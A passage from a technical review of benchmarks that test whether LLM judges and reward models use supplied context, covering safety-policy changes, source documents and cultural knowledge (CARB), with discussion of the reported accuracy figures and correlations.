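| Mistral CARM (7B) | 91.3 | 54.2 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4 | 49.3 | 30.9 |

The request for bad answers hardly affected Llama 3 8B Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo mostly followed the request, but its accuracy stayed above the 14.6% that a complete reversal would have produced.

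The nonsense results are harder to interpret because a judge that followed the instruction "the response should be nonsensical" would prefer the worse answer rather than choose at random. This may be why Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 28.9%, which counts as a failure even though the model clearly reacted to the instruction.

Preference Bench also shows that a test can include a context without testing whether a model uses it. Each pair comes with its own criterion, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the criterion and 86.0% with it. One answer in each pair is usually better under any sensible standard.

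### Changing the definition of "unsafe"

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, ran a similar test on 13 newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges labelled single prompts as safe or unsafe instead of comparing two answers. The team kept the prompts fixed and changed the safety policy. One policy allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. A stricter one banned every mention of a sensitive subject, including the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"

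The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the labels on 779 prompts and answers in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Removing the policy altogether changed accuracy under the original policy by no more than about two points. A judge can therefore agree closely with human labels without using the policy in its instructions, because it learned a similar one in training.

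The judges understood the new policies better than this suggests. When the team presented the same rules as a task of sorting prompts into classes "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many labels. Most also easily applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya mislabeled 15% to 45% of the prompts that were dangerous by ordinary standards and had nothing to do with sport.

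Some of this resistance may be deliberate. If a judge dropped its standards whenever a prompt redefined "unsafe", an attacker could easily disable it. But a company with an unusual policy needs a judge that adopts the definition in the prompt. Overall accuracy won't help the company find one, because accuracy showed no consistent correlation with how readily judges followed a new policy.

These results are compatible with the gains that Yue and colleagues got with instructions based on RewardBench 2's own labels. Those labels probably agree with what most models have learned about safety, whereas Alloula's team asked judges to go against that training.

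Judges used context more readily when it filled a gap in their knowledge. The team collected 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024 and added a short explanation to each. The explanations raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations taken from other prompts made little difference, so the extra text alone did not account for the gain. On the multilingual prompts, explaining local terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew them.

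Context that should be irrelevant can also affect a verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues found in *Context Over Content* that judges' assessments of the same answers shifted systematically when the context included the verdict's consequences for the tested model.

### Judging against a document

Many commercial systems answer questions from retrieved documents or summarise them, so the judge must compare each answer with the document as well as the question. Suppose a report describes a trial with 120 patients. One summary covers every finding but gives the number as 210, and another has the right number but omits a minor side effect. The judge should prefer the second, because completeness should decide only between summaries that are equally faithful to the report. A judge that ranks completeness above faithfulness will pick the first summary even if it detects the error.

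*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests such judgements with ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers in eight groups. Some pairs come from existing human annotations, and others from answers that a model has altered. Salesforce, which developed the benchmark, presents it as a test for summarisation and for systems that retrieve documents, since most earlier benchmarks for judges didn't supply source documents.

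Of the 11 specialised judges and 7 general models tested, OpenAI's o1 did best, but it barely reached 55% consistent accuracy. This measure normally counts a verdict only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, so guessing would give 25% rather than 50%. The result is still poor, but o1 dates from 2024 and newer models may do much better.

An evaluator can't tell from low accuracy on such pairs whether a judge ignored the document or misread it. A reversal would help here too: if the evaluator changed the number in the report to 210 and left both summaries alone, the first summary should win. A judge that gave the same verdict both times can't have relied on that number.

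### Reward models in ten languages

The right answer can also depend on where the user lives. M-RewardBench translates the first RewardBench into other languages, but a translated maths problem has the same answer everywhere. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB), which tests cultural knowledge that varies from place to place.

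CARB has 8,576 questions in English, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese, Thai, German, Russian, Vietnamese, Japanese and Korean. They cover four domains: everyday customs (2,080), values (2,496), idioms (2,000) and safety (2,000). For each question, a strong language model wrote the chosen answer using reference material about the relevant culture. Other models wrote three rejected answers using material about a different culture. For example, a question about China might have a rejected answer that describes Mexican customs.

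This differs from a reversal test because each question belongs to one culture and has one correct answer. A reversal test would also ask the same question about Mexico and check that the Mexican answer now scores highest.

The labels are also less certain than RPR's. Three students checked samples using source material and machine back-translations. They agreed on 72% of judgements about whether the chosen answers were appropriate and 81% about whether the rejected ones were wrong. Questions about values came from the World Values Survey, which people in the same country answer differently, so a reward model could match a culture's typical view and still be wrong for many of its members.

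The best model, Qwen3-235B, picked the right answer 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Generative models took seven of the top ten places, although scalar models led in English. The leading models did best on safety and worst on values.

Zhang and colleagues report that reward models do better in languages with more training data. This isn't true of the top-scoring model, which scored 79.8% in Thai but 71.5% in English. Its three lowest scores were in Arabic, English and Spanish, the languages in which CARB has twice as many questions about values. The mix of questions therefore probably explains part of the difference between languages.

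The team also tested whether misleading cues affect the scores by altering the answers to 100 questions each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish in four ways. Replacing the central cultural fact should change the score a lot, while removing the name of the culture, changing the language or rephrasing the sentences should change it little. The top reward models roughly followed this pattern, but the scores of weaker ones changed more with the superficial edits than with the factual one. A policy trained on the weaker models' scores might learn to mention the user's country instead of learning its customs.

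### Why one benchmark predicted the results

To test whether CARB predicts how well reward models work in practice, the team trained the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B with 17 reward models, using GRPO and multilingual prompts. They then tested the resulting policies on three multilingual benchmarks of regional and cultural knowledge. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results ($r^2 > 0.6$), compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench scores. The contrast was similar with best-of-16 sampling using 20 reward models.

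An $r^2$ of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.77, with a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.91 for 17 reward models. For an $r^2$ of 0.1, the interval for the correlation is about −0.2 to 0.7. The intervals overlap, but the difference between the two correlations is large enough to take seriously.

The simplest explanation is that CARB and the final tests cover the same subjects. M-RewardBench mostly measures chat, safety, maths and code, so there is little reason to expect it to predict which policies do well on questions about local customs. The experiment doesn't show that M-RewardBench is a poor benchmark for other purposes. To find out, the team would have to test the same 17 policies on multilingual maths and code, where M-RewardBench might well predict the results better than CARB.

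GPT-4o was also used on both sides of the correlation. It turned reference material into questions for CARB, translated prompts and wrote some of the chosen answers, and it later graded the policies on two of the three final tests. A reward model whose preferences happened to match GPT-4o's would look good on both CARB and those two tests.

The range of reward models also matters. RewardBench 2's PPO study used the same starting policy and also tested 17 reward models, but its positive correlation depended on three deliberately bad ones. Rerunning the CARB analysis with only the better reward models would show whether CARB can help a developer choose among them.

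### Writing the criteria first

If judges do better with explicit criteria, a developer could have a language model write criteria for every prompt. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) propose this in *CARMO*. The model lists what matters, such as depth for an essay or correctness for a calculation, then scores each answer on every criterion. The total is a weighted sum of these scores. It's better to write the list once per prompt, because a judge that writes a new list for each answer may hold competing answers to different standards.

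The gains on the first RewardBench were mostly small. With GPT-4o as the judge, CARMO raised accuracy on Chat Hard to 82.4%, from 80.4% with a standard judging prompt, a gain of about one standard error for 456 pairs. With GPT-4, accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 79.9% to 78.0%. GPT-4o-mini gained 20 points on Chat Hard but at most about two in the other areas. The lists also vary between runs, and generating them takes extra computation.

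The paper proves that for any finite list of criteria, some possible measure of quality is unrelated to every weighted sum of them. But the proof constructs that measure for the purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary fixed lists fail. The same argument applies to any finite set of scoring rules, including rules that depend on the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to write cultural criteria before their verdicts. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another reasoning reward model of the same size improved from 54.6% to 75.5% when the team retrained it on the same data without their method. Most of the improvement may come from the training data rather than the criteria.

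CARMO's tests used general preference sets, in which the context doesn't change. On RPR without a stated context, it would score about 50%, because criteria derived from the prompt alone can't account for who is asking. CARMO might help considerably when a scenario is stated. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% when it received a criterion and 74.8% when it had to infer from a scenario what mattered. A first step that turned the scenario into the right criterion could recover up to 15 points.
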